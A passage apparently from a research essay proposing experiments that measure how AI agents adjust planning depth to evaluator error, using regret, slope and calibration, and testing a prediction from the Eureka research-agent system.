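In the second phase, the agent picks a depth from one to five and the same program carries out the search. The agent could be a small trained network, a language model, or an existing system that adapts its own lookahead. One such system is *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), in which a language model decides how far to simulate the future with a world model. One version learns to make this choice by reinforcement learning, and the other relies on reflection without further training.

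*Regret* is the success rate of the best fixed depth for that size of error, minus the agent's own success rate. The *slope* is the average change in the agent's depth when the error goes up by one size. With the invented figures, four agents would compare as follows.

| Agent | Depths chosen, from no error to large | Slope | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adjusts | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 4.0 points |
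| Too cautious | 3, 2, 1, 1 | −0.7 | 2.5 points |
| Slow to react | 5, 4, 3, 1 | −1.3 | 1.0 point |
| Ideal | 5, 3, 2, 1 | −1.3 | 0 |

Three is the best fixed depth across the whole range, so adaptation is worthwhile only if it brings an agent's regret below 4.0 points. The slope shows whether the agent adjusts its depth in the right direction, but the last two agents have the same slope and different regret, so the researchers need both measures.

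Lei and Ma estimated the slope for people with the formula

depth = b₀ + b₁ × noise + uᵢ + error

where b₁ is the slope and uᵢ allows for person i usually planning more or less deeply than others. The formula also suits trained agents, with one uᵢ for each. Five hundred decisions by one network are evidence about that network only, so a conclusion about a training method would require several networks trained separately.

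Some agents combine several planning depths instead of choosing one. Xiao and colleagues summarise their agent's choice as a weighted average horizon, the sum of each number of simulated steps multiplied by its weight. When their agent predicts no model error, it gives equal weight to every length from zero to five steps, so the average is 2.5. A researcher who expected 5 would wrongly conclude that the agent had predicted model error.

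The third measure is calibration, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Before it learns the result of a move, the agent should state the probability that the move is right. Asking for a description in words alone is risky because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models, including GPT-5.4, kept to a narrow range of moderate terms whatever the actual uncertainty, although some of this may have been sensible caution. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) paired words with numbers in ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent). If 2,000 decisions were spread evenly over these classes, the success rate in each would have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

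Calibration helps explain why an agent chose a bad depth. If its regret is high but its confidence is accurate, the agent detects that its moves are unreliable but does not use this information to choose a better depth. If its confidence is also inaccurate, it may not have detected the problem.

### The Eureka prediction

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, make a prediction that this design could test. Eureka organises AI agents for long research tasks, and it has to decide how many future steps to plan in detail when later results may make them irrelevant. Suppose planning a step costs c, whether the system does it now or later, and planning it early saves b if the step is still needed. Early planning is then worthwhile if the probability p that the step stays valid is at least

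c / (c + b)

If c and b are equal, p must be at least one half, so a system whose plan has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each further step should plan six steps ahead, and one with an 80 per cent chance should plan three. Wong and colleagues predict that the number of steps a system chooses to plan should not rise as this uncertainty grows. They say a systematic rise would show a fault in their model or in the estimated probabilities.

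Their experiment compared four planning strategies on 16,000 task graphs. Eureka's strategy had a median cost of 4,506, compared with 11,573.5 for planning everything at the start. This supports planning in stages, but the experiment did not compare levels of uncertainty, so it does not test the prediction. Researchers could test it in the points game by redrawing later positions with a known probability after each move and deducting points for every step the agent plans.

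Evaluator noise is a different kind of uncertainty because it leaves the planned steps valid. It doesn't change p, so Eureka's formula predicts no change in depth, but the best depth may rise. With an exact evaluator, the agent finds the right move in one step, and even a small penalty per step makes it worse to plan further. When the scores contain independent noise, further steps make the comparison more accurate, and this benefit can outweigh the penalty unless the noise is very large. The rule for whether one more step lowers the error bound also favors planning deeper when the evaluator is less accurate. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.95, doubling the evaluator's largest error from 10 to 20 raises the best depth from about five steps to about ten.

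An agent that planned less in response to any uncertainty would pass a test of Eureka's prediction but could fail a test with evaluator noise, so the researchers should run both.

### Telling the agent or letting it find out

Some agents could receive a statement such as "the scores have a typical error of 2 points", while others see a record of past scores and true values. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) made a similar comparison for risky choices, giving 20 language models either explicit probabilities or a history of outcomes.

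It is better to compare an agent's planning depth with the depth an ideal learner would choose from the same record of past errors. Judging an agent that has seen only five errors by the depth that is best for someone who knows their exact standard deviation would be unfair. Even an ideal learner can estimate the standard deviation only to within about 32 per cent from five errors, and to within about 16 per cent from 20.

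The agent could also build up the record as it plays. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models nine work contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and deducted a dollar for failure. The models could see their earlier results. They were capable of half the tasks on average, so accepting every contract or none would have earned nothing. A depth experiment could likewise set the payoffs so that always searching deeply and never searching deeply earn the same amount.

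Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, studied how models use reliability that is stated in the prompt or learned in training. Their problem was simpler than planning: a model predicts numbers with the help of a description that may belong to a different task. Small networks trained on data in which 90 per cent of descriptions were relevant gave a description about 88 per cent of full weight, even when every description in the test was relevant. A description therefore replaced only 60 per cent as many examples for them as for an ideal predictor. Language models used the reliability stated in the prompt mainly when they could reason before answering, so an experiment on planning depth should test them with and without reasoning.

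The networks had no examples that would have revealed the change, so their failure does not show that they could never adapt. A fair test of whether an adjustment carries over to new errors must give the agent some evidence of those errors. The researchers could train an agent on three kinds of error, then test it on the fourth with a record of past mistakes. They could repeat this with a different kind left out each time.

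### Other explanations for a change in depth

An agent may choose a shallow search because it takes less effort. One version of the experiment should therefore require the same effort at every depth. For a language model, this means that choosing depth five must take no more writing than choosing depth one. In a second version, the researchers can penalize each step and include the penalty when they calculate regret.

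A language model told that its scores are unreliable may also take this as a hint to plan less. Researchers can check by giving some models a false statement about the scores' reliability, along with a record that contradicts it. They can also add independent noise to the scores, since the right response to such noise is often to search deeper. A model that searched shallowly whenever it read the word "unreliable" would have high regret in those tests.

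Planning depth is harder to measure if the agent does its own search. The number of future moves in its written reasoning is a poor measure, since deleting the deeper parts hardly changed the moves of language models in four-in-a-row. A more direct method is to change one score three steps ahead so that a different first move becomes best. If the agent's choice stays the same across many such changes, it is probably not using scores at that depth.

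An agent that changes its planning depth may also change its breadth, the number of options it considers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents could choose how many candidate plans to generate, up to four. They averaged 3.35 plans over 15,598 episodes, with benchmark averages from 3.18 to 3.88. Chen and colleagues found that language models that looked further ahead also tended to consider more first moves. An agent that switched from six steps with two options each to three steps with four options each would halve its depth but still compare 64 final positions. Researchers should fix the number of options in one version of the experiment and record it in the other, so that they can estimate the effects of depth and breadth separately.
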